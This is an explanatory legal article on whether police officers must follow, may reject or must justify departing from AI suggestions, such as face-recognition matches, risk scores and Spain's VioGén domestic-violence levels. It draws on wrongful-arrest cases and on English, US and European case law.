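# Rules on when police officers must follow, may reject, or must justify departing from AI suggestions in criminal investigations

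## What is an AI suggestion in a criminal investigation, and what choice does the officer have?

Police forces in many countries use software that can name a possible suspect, rate how dangerous a person is, estimate the chance of solving a crime or draft an officer's report. Each of these outputs is an *AI suggestion*, meaning a computer system's proposal of a person, risk level, line of inquiry or step for an officer to consider. The rules on how officers must respond come partly from long-standing law on arrest and evidence, and partly from newer statutes, court decisions and police policies on artificial intelligence. They differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and some places have no specific rule.

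The software's output affects a person only when an officer acts on it, for example by knocking on a door or applying for a warrant. The rules discussed here apply at that point.

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) lists 58 machine-learning tools across policing, the courts, prisons and probation. Police and other bodies had deployed 33% of them and trialled another 38%. Forty-three serve the investigation stage, and only two serve the decision whether to charge someone. The list draws on public documents and 16 interviews, and many forces are missing from it, so the true number of tools is probably higher.

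### A burglary and a face search

Suppose a camera records a burglar's face. A detective uploads a still image to a facial recognition system, which converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of stored police photographs. The system returns a *candidate list*, which ranks the photographs that most resemble the image and gives each a similarity score. A man named Hale is at the top, with a score of 91%. Police photographed Hale four years ago after an arrest that led to no charge. He lives 100 miles from the burglary, and the detective knows nothing else about him.

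Hale is fictional, but his situation closely follows a real one. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* recounts that in January 2026, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, and *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reported that a face search had matched him with footage of the suspect. The system held his photograph because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but police still held him for almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police said that they based the arrest on the investigating officers' own visual assessment after the match. Choudhury, who has a beard, said that the man in the footage had no facial hair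 and looked about ten years younger.

The 91% beside Hale's name is one program's measure of how alike two images are, not the chance that Hale is the burglar. The burglar may not be in the database, in which case every name on the list is wrong. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) describes Robert Dillon's lawsuit against three Florida police agencies, in which he makes this point. Police arrested Dillon after a search returned him as a 93% match for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home.

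### The main kinds of suggestion

A candidate list gives the detective a name to investigate, but she still has to establish whether that person committed the crime. UK police run about 25,000 searches of this type a month against some 19 million police photographs, according to Wilding and Booth. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, tells officers to treat a match as intelligence, not fact. This caution is justified because research for the Home Office found that, at certain settings, the algorithm produced false positives for 5.5% of black faces and 4.0% of Asian faces, compared with 0.04% of white faces.

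With a live camera alert, by contrast, software compares the faces of people in a public place with a watchlist of people police already want to find. When it finds a resemblance, an officer nearby has perhaps a minute to decide whether to stop the person. The officer must determine whether the passer-by is the person on the list, and identity documents may settle that on the spot. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, cites police figures from a 2026 trial in Western Australia, where more than 905,000 scans produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. Police do not always run the cameras. In Reno, Nevada, in September 2023, a casino's system flagged a truck driver named Jason Killinger as a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned. According to his lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*,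 police officers handcuffed him despite his protests, and he spent about 11 hours in custody.

Some programs produce a risk score, a prediction about a person's future that need not concern any particular crime. *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (Babuta and Oswald, 2019) describes two British examples. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool estimated how likely a person was to commit a violent or non-violent offence over the next two years, and it helped officers decide who could join a programme that kept offenders out of court. Avon and Somerset Constabulary gave neighbourhood officers an app with daily risk profiles of registered offenders, and its models also estimated how likely someone was to become a victim. An officer who sees such a score has to decide how strictly, or how protectively, to treat the person. Babuta and Oswald warn that a tool that is highly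 accurate for a large group may still be very inaccurate for particular individuals in it.

A solvability score estimates whether more work on a case is likely to identify an offender and support a charge, and the officer decides whether to continue or close the file. In the burglary example, a low score could end the inquiry before anyone ran the face search, and the householder would lose out. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 30 police officers, community representatives and academics judged 13 uses of AI, each with a deployed example. Five groups rated AI advice on whether to carry an investigation forward, and three called the risk unacceptable while two called it medium. All four groups that rated risk prediction for suspects called it unacceptable, while all three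 that rated live facial recognition settled on medium. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so these ratings may not match the views of police officers or the public in general.

Language models, programs that generate text, can propose leads and draft documents. Taka and colleagues found that British forces were testing them on witness statements, document summaries, interview questions and lists of the points that prosecutors must prove, with little evaluation so far. An officer can sign a draft, correct it or throw it away, but other people later rely on the text to decide whether the officer acted lawfully. In autumn 2026 an Arizona court commissioner released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving, because the trooper's report carried a notice that it had been "generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and the commissioner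 could not tell which factual claims came from the trooper, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*. Prosecutors could still pursue the charges. A federal judge in Chicago had raised a similar worry in November 2025 about an immigration agent who gave ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a narrative for a use-of-force report, according to The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns*.

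### Discretion, suspicion and probable cause

*Officer discretion* is the officer's legal freedom to choose between acting, not acting and acting differently. The law limits that freedom by requiring justification before an officer interferes with someone's liberty. In the United States, a brief stop requires *reasonable suspicion*, meaning specific facts that point to criminal activity. An arrest requires *probable cause*, a higher standard that courts describe as a fair probability, not certainty. In England and Wales, section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence, if the officer also reasonably believes the arrest is necessary. Hale could therefore be easier to arrest in Milton Keynes than in Michigan on the same evidence, although the necessity test gives him some protection that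 American law does not.

These thresholds permit an arrest but do not usually require one. A detective who has enough evidence to arrest Hale can still ask him to come in for an interview, or check his phone records first.

In a North Dakota case, two police departments responded differently to the same AI suggestion. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* summarises the lawsuit filed by Angela Lipps, whom a search of the Clearview AI face database linked to a series of bank thefts in 2025. Police in West Fargo reportedly declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, but police in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant. Lipps spent more than five months in jail. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her bank records showed her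 buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. North Dakota had no statute on AI in police investigations, so the outcome depended on the general law of probable cause and on which department handled the case.

### Where binding rules come from

A legislature can write the rule into a statute, as Maryland did for facial recognition in 2024. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports a complaint from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, that the state never specified what further investigation a match requires. The EU's AI Act is also binding, and Jorgensen and colleagues note that it requires human oversight of high-risk police systems but contains broad exceptions for law enforcement.

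In the UK, codes of practice rank below statute, and guidance ranks below the codes. Courts must take the codes under the 1984 Act into account where they are relevant, but breaching one does not by itself make an officer liable. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021) refers forces to a checklist whose first principle is that an algorithm should be "Advisory". Local documents can also carry legal weight. In the 2020 *Bridges* case on live facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal ruled that where no statute specifically governs the technology, police need policies, which may be local, to meet the human rights requirement to act "in accordance with the law".

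Courts also make rules when they decide individual disputes. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque after a face match. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the police department's own policy already said a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. At this early stage of the case, the judge must assume that Osorio's account is true, which would mean that the detective ignored a clear policy.

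A settlement can fill the same gap, but only for the city that signs it. To end a lawsuit, Detroit agreed in 2024 that its police would need independent evidence beyond a machine lead before obtaining a warrant, according to Eurasia Review.

### Five possible rules

Whatever its source, a rule on AI suggestions will usually take one of the forms in this table, or combine several of them.

| Rule | What it would mean for the detective and Hale |
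| --- | --- |
| Must follow | She has to act on the match, whatever she thinks of it. |
| Must not act on it alone (a *sole-basis ban*) | She may investigate Hale, but may not arrest him until she has other evidence, such as his fingerprint at the scene. |
| May reject | She may drop Hale from the inquiry if she thinks the match is wrong. |
| Must give reasons | She has to state why she pursued Hale, or why she dropped him. |
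| Must record | She has to keep the image, the full candidate list, the scores and a note of what she did. |

An officer cannot have both a duty to follow a suggestion and a right to reject it. The duty is much milder if "follow" means making inquiries about Hale than if it means arresting him. A police force could adopt the other four rules together.

A record shows what the software returned and what the officer then did, while reasons explain the officer's choice. An Ohio case shows why the record matters separately. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) summarises a brief in which the defence lawyers' association argues that a detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" of a suspect. The search had produced photographs of several people, and the detective's affidavit did not mention facial recognition. If that is right, no explanation from the detective could have helped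 the judge, who did not know that the software had returned several possible matches.

### Two ways to be wrong

The detective can err by following a wrong suggestion and arresting an innocent Hale, or by rejecting a right one and letting a guilty Hale go. Officers with a duty to follow suggestions reject fewer correct matches, but they must also act on every mistaken one. A ban on using a match as the sole basis for an arrest protects innocent people who resemble offenders, but it also prevents arrests in some burglaries where the match was correct and no other evidence turned up. An officer who arrests the wrong man also stops looking for the right one, so following a wrong suggestion can let a guilty person go too.

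Wrongful arrests are much easier to count than correct suggestions that officers rejected. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) cites an ACLU tally of at least 15 people whom American police have arrested since 2019 based on bad face matches. Those people complain and sue, but a burglar won't complain that a detective set aside a correct match, so the harm from rejecting good suggestions goes mostly unrecorded.

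The balance also depends on the kind of suggestion. With a candidate list from a face search, the worse mistake is usually jailing the wrong person. With a score that warns someone is likely to become a victim of violence, ignoring a correct warning may lead to a death, while acting on a false one may lead only to an unnecessary visit. A rule that suits face searches could therefore do harm if lawmakers applied it to victim risk scores.

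*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, makes the first error more likely. Psychologists have measured it in experiments. In *State v. Tolbert*, the brief in the Ohio case, Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues contend that it often compromises human review of face matches. An officer who compares Hale's photograph with the footage already knows that the software ranked Hale first.

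Care alone does not solve the problem in face searches, because the software selects people who look like the offender, and an innocent candidate may still seem to match after an honest and thorough comparison. Reason reports that the ACLU makes the same objection to photo line-ups after a match, since a witness who picks out the candidate may only be confirming the resemblance that led the software to select him. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office pursued Jalil Richardson over a stolen car on an 85% match, and the only other investigative step that Reason could identify was a photo line-up. Time cards showed that Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, some 400 miles away. The detective needs *independent evidence*, which points to Hale without depending on the suggestion, such as the fingerprint in the table above.

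## Can the law require an officer to follow an AI suggestion?

The law can require an officer to read an AI suggestion or look into it. Creating a duty to arrest someone because software suggested him is much harder. English law makes the arresting officer personally answerable for the grounds of an arrest, and American law requires probable cause whatever the software suggests. A legislature can change some of these limits, but a chief constable has far less power to do so through internal policy.

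In the burglary case, the possible duties would require very different things of the detective. A duty to consider would require her to open the candidate list and think about Hale. A duty to inquire would require her to take some step, such as finding out where he was on the night of the burglary. A duty to use force would require her to arrest him, or to stop him in the street if a live camera picked him out.

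### Reading the suggestion

The law of arrest does not prevent a legislature or police force from requiring officers to open and consider an AI suggestion. English administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, already comes close to requiring this, because a court can set aside a decision if the decision-maker ignored relevant information. Grace (2019), in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?*, lists this failure among the arguments a claimant could use against a police algorithm. A claimant could use the same argument against an officer who never opened a reliable warning that someone was in danger.

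An officer can satisfy such a duty with a glance, though. Durham Constabulary had a more definite requirement for custody officers using the first version of its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), who also had to make their own prediction each time of whether the person would be arrested again. Police Professional's *Police machine learning may have 'unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate'* reports a call for guidance to set out a clear process for cases where an officer's conclusion differs from the algorithm's. Under such a process, an officer who disagreed with a score might have to refer the case to a supervisor, but would not have to follow the score.

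### Making inquiries

English detectives already have a duty that can require them to check an AI suggestion. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. A face match can provide such a line. Once the detective has Hale's name, she would struggle to justify ignoring the list without checking whether he could have been in town.

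The same duty covers evidence of innocence. Alvi Choudhury gave the police a line of inquiry that pointed away from him when he offered proof of his work meetings in Southampton. The other photographs on a candidate list may also be lines of inquiry, particularly if their scores are close to the top score.

What is reasonable depends on the case. A match between a blurred image and someone 100 miles away may not justify a week of a detective's time, so the code does not make any AI suggestion binding. A legislature could limit officers' discretion by requiring them to check every match above a certain score. The law of arrest would not prevent this, because looking at a shift rota does not deprive anyone of liberty. Some inquiries, such as getting Hale's phone records, would still need separate legal authority.

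Shanghai's "206" system, which the city's courts began developing with the company iFlytek in 2017, works somewhat like this. Police, prosecutors and judges all use it. It compares a case file with a standard list of the evidence needed for each type of offence, and prompts the user when an item is missing or two items conflict. If a detective ignores a prompt, the prosecutor can see the gap in the same system, so the detective has good reason to comply even if no rule requires it. The prompts mostly concern evidence for cases the police already have, and a mistaken one would usually waste an officer's time rather than lead to the detention of an unconnected person. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from the Shanghai court officials who promoted it, so it is hard to judge how often officers resist its prompts.

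Even a duty that only sends officers to look can delay the response to other emergencies. Chicago used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects sounds resembling gunfire, and sent patrols to its alerts whether or not anyone had called. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated its effect on emergency calls by comparing police districts that received it at different times. After it arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send an officer to the most urgent calls, and officers reached the scene nearly two minutes later than before. The delays were worst when few officers were free, since an officer attending an alert is unavailable to answer a call. The study was not a randomised experiment, so its estimates depend on the districts otherwise following similar trends. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

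### Arresting on the suggestion: *O'Hara*

The main obstacle to a duty to arrest comes from a murder case in Northern Ireland, which reached the European Court of Human Rights as *Case of O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001). The Provisional IRA claimed responsibility for killing Kurt Konig, who worked for the caterers of police canteens in Londonderry, in November 1985. According to the British government's account, four informants who did not know of one another each named the same people, including Gerard O'Hara, a prominent member of Sinn Féin. The police intelligence branch told a detective superintendent, who told an inspector, who briefed a constable. The constable arrested O'Hara the same morning. Police questioned him, held him for six days and thirteen hours, and released him without charge.

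O'Hara sued. The constable testified that the inspector had told him O'Hara was involved in the murder, but nobody asked him in court what else he had heard at the briefing. The trial judge called the evidence scanty and said he was "only just satisfied" that the arrest was lawful. The police won at trial and on appeal.

In the House of Lords case *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (decided 1996, reported 1997), counsel for the police argued that a superior officer's order was enough by itself to give a constable reasonable grounds for suspicion. Lord Steyn rejected this. Everyone accepted that a bare request from a colleague of equal or lower rank was not enough, and he asked how a superior's rank could make a difference. The statute gave the power of arrest to the individual constable and made that constable accountable for using it. An officer may rely on hearsay,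 an informer's tip or information that later turns out to be wrong, but she must know the information when she makes the arrest and must genuinely suspect the person because of it. O'Hara, the man arrested, still lost because the judges accepted that the constable had probably learned enough at the briefing.

A computer has no rank. If a program displayed only the words "arrest Hale", the detective would have an instruction but no grounds, as in the situation Lord Steyn described. Her position would be no better if there were good reasons for the instruction that the program did not display. Lord Steyn explained that an arrest is unlawful when the arresting officer knows of no reasonable grounds for it, even if a colleague holds evidence that would have supplied them. The same should apply to evidence in a database.

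Even if the program showed its evidence, the detective would still have to personally suspect Hale. Lawmakers can order the detective to read the evidence and punish her for ignoring it, but they cannot make her believe it. If she examines the match, decides that the faces differ and arrests Hale because a rule requires it, she lacks the genuine suspicion needed for a lawful arrest.

### *Hough* and the computer entry

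The rule in *O'Hara* protects people less than it may appear to, because an officer who chooses to rely on a computer is usually legally safe. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire*, which the Court of Appeal decided in January 2001, police stopped a car with a damaged windscreen, and a routine check of the police computer brought up a warning that the occupant might be carrying a firearm. A rapid response team arrested and handcuffed the passenger and searched him roughly, but found no weapon. Law Gazette's *Tort* records that the trial judge awarded him £10,000 plus interest because the police had not shown that whoever typed the warning had reasonable grounds for it.

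The Court of Appeal overturned the award. The judges held that only the arresting officer's grounds mattered, and that the warning gave him ample justification. As the summary *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police* explains, they repeated that an officer can never be a "mere conduit" for someone else and may not rely solely on an instruction to arrest. They also thought a computer entry was likely to provide the objective justification for suspicion. If a tip from the public can do so, they reasoned, it should still do so after an officer types it into a computer.

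An officer therefore has no duty to follow an AI suggestion, but she has a good defence if she does. The defence is weaker for a face match than for the entry in *Hough*. The judges compared that entry to a tip, in which a person reports something about the suspect. The candidate list that names Hale contains only a similarity score, with no report about him. Oswald and Grace (2016), in *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis*, expected courts to be asked whether an algorithm's output can supply reasonable grounds under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. They also point out that police grade ordinary intelligence for reliability. A similarity score of 91% is not such a grade, and an officer who treated it as one would have a poor basis for suspecting Hale. This is consistent with *Hough*, where the judges said that whether an entry is enough depends on all the circumstances.

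*Hough* also predates the general necessity test for arrests, which came into force in 2006. Since then, a computer warning that gives an officer reason to suspect someone has not been enough by itself to justify an arrest. Hale might have come to the police station voluntarily, with a solicitor and a train ticket, in which case arresting him might not have been necessary.

### What happens when the computer's message is an order

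The High Court case *Gary Wimblett v The Chief Constable of Lancashire Constabulary* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a binding suggestion. Wimblett was accused of breaching a court order that protected his former wife. A Lancashire constable could not find him in Blackpool and put a "wanted" notice on the national police computer, marked with a power of arrest. Weeks later Wimblett went to a police station in Torquay, where a local officer arrested him. Police held him there for about 16 hours, drove him to Blackpool for an interview, and eventually took no further action. He sued only the Lancashire force, arguing that its notice had caused the arrest.

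He lost in June 2026. Mrs Justice Dias held that the notice told officers elsewhere that they could arrest him if the legal conditions were met, but did not order them to arrest him "come what may". The Torquay officer still had to decide whether those conditions were met. The form had no space for the first constable to explain why an arrest was necessary.

She contrasted this with a direct order that leaves the arresting officer no room for judgement. An arrest made on such an order, she said, would almost inevitably be unlawful, because the officer would not have exercised his own discretion. The person who gave the order could also be liable, even if he had acted in good faith. She found no order of that kind in the case before her, so these remarks do not bind later courts as her ruling on the notice does. But if a chief constable told officers to arrest everyone the software flagged,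 each alert would become a direct order, and her remarks suggest that the force could face a claim for false imprisonment over every arrest that followed.

The judgment also shows why software is badly placed to decide that an arrest is necessary. Mrs Justice Dias thought it wrong in principle to require a briefing officer to have a view on whether an arrest will be necessary at a future moment he cannot predict. Similarly, a program that computes a risk score on Monday cannot predict the circumstances in which an officer will meet the person on Thursday.

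### Could Parliament remove the obstacle?

The rule in *O'Hara* depends on the wording of statutes that require reasonable grounds, and Parliament has not always required them. A 1978 law for Northern Ireland let a constable arrest anyone "whom he suspects of being a terrorist", without requiring reasonable grounds. When the House of Lords considered that power in 1984, Lord Roskill said that the arresting officer had no duty to question his superior's instructions, and perhaps no right to. Parliament repealed the provision in 1987.

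Mental health law offers a milder example. Hospital managers in England may detain a patient based on an application that appears to be in order, without making their own judgement. When one such application turned out to be unlawful, the Court of Appeal held in 2011 that the managers had acted lawfully and that the professional who made the application had wrongfully caused the detention. Parliament could in theory write a similar rule for police, under which an officer could act on a properly issued alert without being liable, and whoever issued a bad alert would be liable instead. For software, the statute would have to say whether the issuer was the analyst who ran the search, the force that bought the program or the company that wrote it.

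Human rights law would then become the barrier. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to arrest someone for an offence only on "reasonable suspicion" or where they reasonably consider the arrest necessary to prevent a crime or an escape. O'Hara took his case to Strasbourg and argued that British law allowed senior officers to use a constable as a tool in a planned arrest, since the courts looked only at what the constable had been told. The court found no violation in the arrest, which was made on a superior's briefing based on information that four informants had independently given the police (European Court of Human Rights, official note on *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom*, 2001). A single match from a single program is much weaker support, so the ruling would give little support to a government that wanted to make such matches binding. British courts cannot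 strike down an Act of Parliament that breaches the Convention, though they can declare it incompatible.

### "Shall arrest" in the United States

American law places less weight on what the arresting officer personally knows. An officer may act on a colleague's bulletin without learning the reasons behind it, but the arrest is unconstitutional if the colleague lacked probable cause, as the Supreme Court held in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971). In *Hough*, by contrast, the grounds of the person who made the entry did not matter. It would be easier in America than in England to tell officers to make arrests that someone else had decided on, but that person would need probable cause. The Kentucky judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's claim proceed did not think an uncorroborated face match was enough.

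Many states have laws under which an officer "shall arrest" someone when there is probable cause to believe that they committed domestic violence or broke a protective order. These laws look like a model for a duty to act on a computer's warning, but *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) shows how weakly they can bind. In June 1999 Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of a restraining order. She contacted the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly that evening and into the night, and according to her complaint they did almost nothing. He murdered the girls, drove to the police station and opened fire, and officers shot him dead.

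Colorado's statute said that an officer "shall arrest" in these circumstances or, if an arrest was impractical, seek a warrant. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that Gonzales had no constitutional right to have the statute enforced. Justice Scalia wrote that police discretion had long existed alongside statutes that sounded mandatory, and that a legislature would need stronger language to remove it. He added that even if the police had a duty to enforce the statute, Gonzales would not necessarily have a personal entitlement that she could sue over.

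The ruling concerned only the federal Constitution, so Colorado remained free to discipline an officer who ignored the statute or to create a right to sue under its own law. But if a court reads discretion into "shall arrest" when a mother is telephoning the police about her missing children, it may well read discretion into "shall act on the alert" too. The arrest statutes also require an arrest only once there is probable cause, so they do not make a weak suggestion sufficient grounds for one.

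The starkest account of officers being told to obey a machine comes from immigration enforcement, which follows different rules from criminal investigation. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government databases for their faces. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match in the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated the person was not a citizen. This is a political opponent's account of what officials told him, and it does not show how officers use the app in practice. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory of its AI systems still listed the app as in use.

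If the account is right, the instruction goes further than a duty to arrest on a match, because it also requires the officer to set aside evidence that the match is wrong. ICE has no power to hold American citizens for deportation. A birth certificate is therefore evidence of whether the officer has authority to hold the person, and a department cannot create that authority by calling a face match conclusive.

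### When a police force binds its own officers

A force that cannot order arrests might still want to require its officers to accept a risk score or to close every case below a certain solvability score. The English rule against *fettering* discretion restricts such policies. When Parliament gives a public body a choice, the body may adopt a policy on how to make it, but may not apply the policy so rigidly that it no longer really chooses.

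The leading case on the rule against fettering, *British Oxygen* (1971), arose from a government policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy because officials were still willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. *O'Hara* protects the individual constable's judgement at the moment of arrest. The rule against fettering also applies to decisions that involve no arrest, such as who gets a place on a rehabilitation programme or which burglaries detectives work on.

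Marion Oswald, a law professor who studies police technology, applied the rule to software. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argues that long-standing rules on public discretion can guide the use of algorithms if lawyers interpret them for the new setting. In later slides on policing, Oswald (2022) describes a less obvious way to break the rule. A tool may count only the factors that suggest risk, or only those that are easy to turn into data. If officers decide by the tool's score, they have narrowed their discretion to those factors, even though no policy told them to ignore anything else.

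Kent Police, for example, tried software called EBIT to help decide which reported crimes to investigate. Suppose a force with a similar tool closed every burglary below a set score, and a neighbour then came forward with video of the thief's car, which the score did not take into account. *British Oxygen* would forbid a detective from refusing to look at the video because the score was final. If she looked at it and still closed the case, the householder would find it much harder to challenge her decision in court.

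Oswald's slides also quote the psychologists Cooke and Michie, who wrote that a decision-maker finds it hard to disregard a number even when she has detailed and credible evidence against it. A force could therefore call its tool advisory and still end up with officers who always follow its suggestions. A claimant would have to prove this from the pattern of the officers' decisions, since the written policy would look harmless.

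The rule has other limits. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* describes case law ranging from courts that give policies very little weight to courts that have let officials apply them almost automatically. A related rule stops an official from handing a decision to someone else without authority, but Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, finds that the courts have long allowed a great deal of delegation within public bodies and that the rule will have serious trouble dealing with algorithms. Neither rule binds Parliament. If a statute required every file below a certain score to be closed, the officer would have no discretion to fetter, and a householder would need another argument, perhaps from human rights law.

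### How good is the case for a duty?

A sensible legislature might still want to bind officers because officers are inconsistent and often wrong. In the lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Sales (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that accurate automation can support the rule of law by removing capriciousness, since a program applies the same rules to everyone. Programs can also keep a good audit trail, which helps people understand and challenge decisions. Lawrence Sherman, a criminologist who worked on HART, said in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that a machine can draw on a hundred thousand past custody decisions, more than any officer will ever see.

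West Fargo and Fargo police treated the same face match differently in the Angela Lipps case, which shows why consistency matters. A duty to follow the match would have made the two departments consistent, but both would have been wrong. They would have been equally consistent under a duty to corroborate it, and Lipps would have stayed out of jail. Consistency is therefore a reason for a legislature to adopt a clear rule, but not a basis for choosing which one.

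A flaw in a compulsory tool also affects everyone it scores until somebody notices, whereas a careless detective affects only the people in her own cases. Officers who had to follow the tool's suggestions would have little reason to report the flaw. A force can still keep a full record of those suggestions for auditing without requiring officers to follow them.

Accuracy would be a better argument for requiring officers to follow AI suggestions if the tools were accurate enough. HART's developers trained it on 104,000 past custody records from Durham, then tested it on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013 by comparing its forecasts with what happened over the next two years. It was right 62.8% of the time. Among people who went on to the most serious outcomes, it was right in 52.7% of cases, down from 72.6% during development. A custody officer with a duty to follow the tool would have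 had to treat nearly half of the most dangerous people as less dangerous than they were. Newer tools may do better, but a legislature would need similar test results from the force that planned to use the tool before requiring officers to follow it.

Even a tool that outperforms the average officer will sometimes lack a fact that the officer has. The detective may learn that Hale was in hospital on the night of the burglary, which comparing photographs could not reveal. Officers also reject good suggestions for bad reasons, and researchers have measured in several settings whether people's corrections help or hurt. A rule that required the detective to follow the suggestion unless she had a specific contrary fact, such as Hale's hospital stay, would avoid the worst results, but it would not be a strict duty to follow.

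The case for requiring officers to follow an AI suggestion is strongest when the software proposes a mild protective step, such as visiting a woman whom it rates as in danger from her former partner. Such a duty would not conflict with *O'Hara*, since an officer doesn't need reasonable suspicion to knock on a door and ask whether someone is safe. The Chicago figures are a reason to estimate the officer hours needed before imposing it, however. Spain has gone further than most countries with VioGén, a system that scores the danger to victims of domestic violence and ties police protection to the score.

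## What happened where police were tied to a computed score?

Police in Spain must fill in a form in the VioGén system for every case of violence by a man against his partner or former partner. They may not reduce the risk level that the software computes, and they must give the woman the protection attached to that level. No score requires them to arrest anyone. Police in the Basque Country use a tool that leaves more to the officer's judgment. Kent Police in England used a score in deciding whether to keep investigating a minor assault.

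### From the form to the protection

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025. An officer, never the woman herself, completes the form and must try to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man she accuses. The officer marks each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes an earlier form, whose 39 items covered the severity of past assaults, the man's jealousy, unemployment or drug use, and whether the woman was pregnant or depended on him for money.

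The software adds up the answers, giving more weight to those that research has linked to repeat violence, and assigns a level of low, medium, high or extreme. It uses no machine learning, and the cut-offs between levels do not change as cases accumulate. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. The officer must make an assessment before the woman leaves the police station, and then has up to 72 hours to improve it.

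At the low level, police must give the woman emergency numbers and safety advice, stay in contact with her, and ask the man to hand over any licensed guns. The medium level adds an in-person interview, occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools, and an escort to court if she may be in danger. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that for the highest scores, police handed out alarm buttons, tracked the man's movements or guarded the woman's home. Officers may add to the required measures. If they lack the staff to carry them out, they must tell whoever can assign more and record the problem in the system.

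The level also determines when officers must reassess the case: within 72 hours if it is extreme, seven days if high and 30 days if medium. Low-risk cases can wait 60 days if a court order is in force, or 90 if not.

A high level does not prove the man guilty. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the ministry's manual for officers, calls the result an estimate to help a professional decide and says it in no way proves the reported facts.

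### Up but not down

An officer's decision to reject or change an AI suggestion is an *override*. VioGén has a *one-way override*, meaning that an officer may raise the level if the woman's protection requires it because of something the form does not capture, but may not lower it. The level can fall only when a later assessment, with new answers, produces a lower one. Elsewhere in the same document, Ministerio del Interior states that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system, which sounds like a wider power than the detailed rules allow.

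This restriction predates the 2025 rules, as AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that officers could only increase the score. The 2025 rules abolished the lowest of the five old levels, "no apreciado", which meant that the form had detected no particular risk. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, 45% of cases had been at that level. The ministry explained that the label was hard to reconcile with the serious assaults that some women given it later suffered. An official bulletin with figures to the end of October 2025, Ministerio del Interior (2025), confirms the four remaining levels.

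Every woman who reports now starts at "low" or above, but this may help her little, because the first measure listed for that level is the same guidance police would offer any other citizen.

### Did officers stop thinking?

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, started its external audit in 2021 with the Ana Bella Foundation, which campaigns against gender violence. Its best-known finding is that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases, and it concluded that police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas (2024) credits the 95% figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2014 study for it, so the two organisations are repeating one measurement. The ministry has since issued new protocols in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

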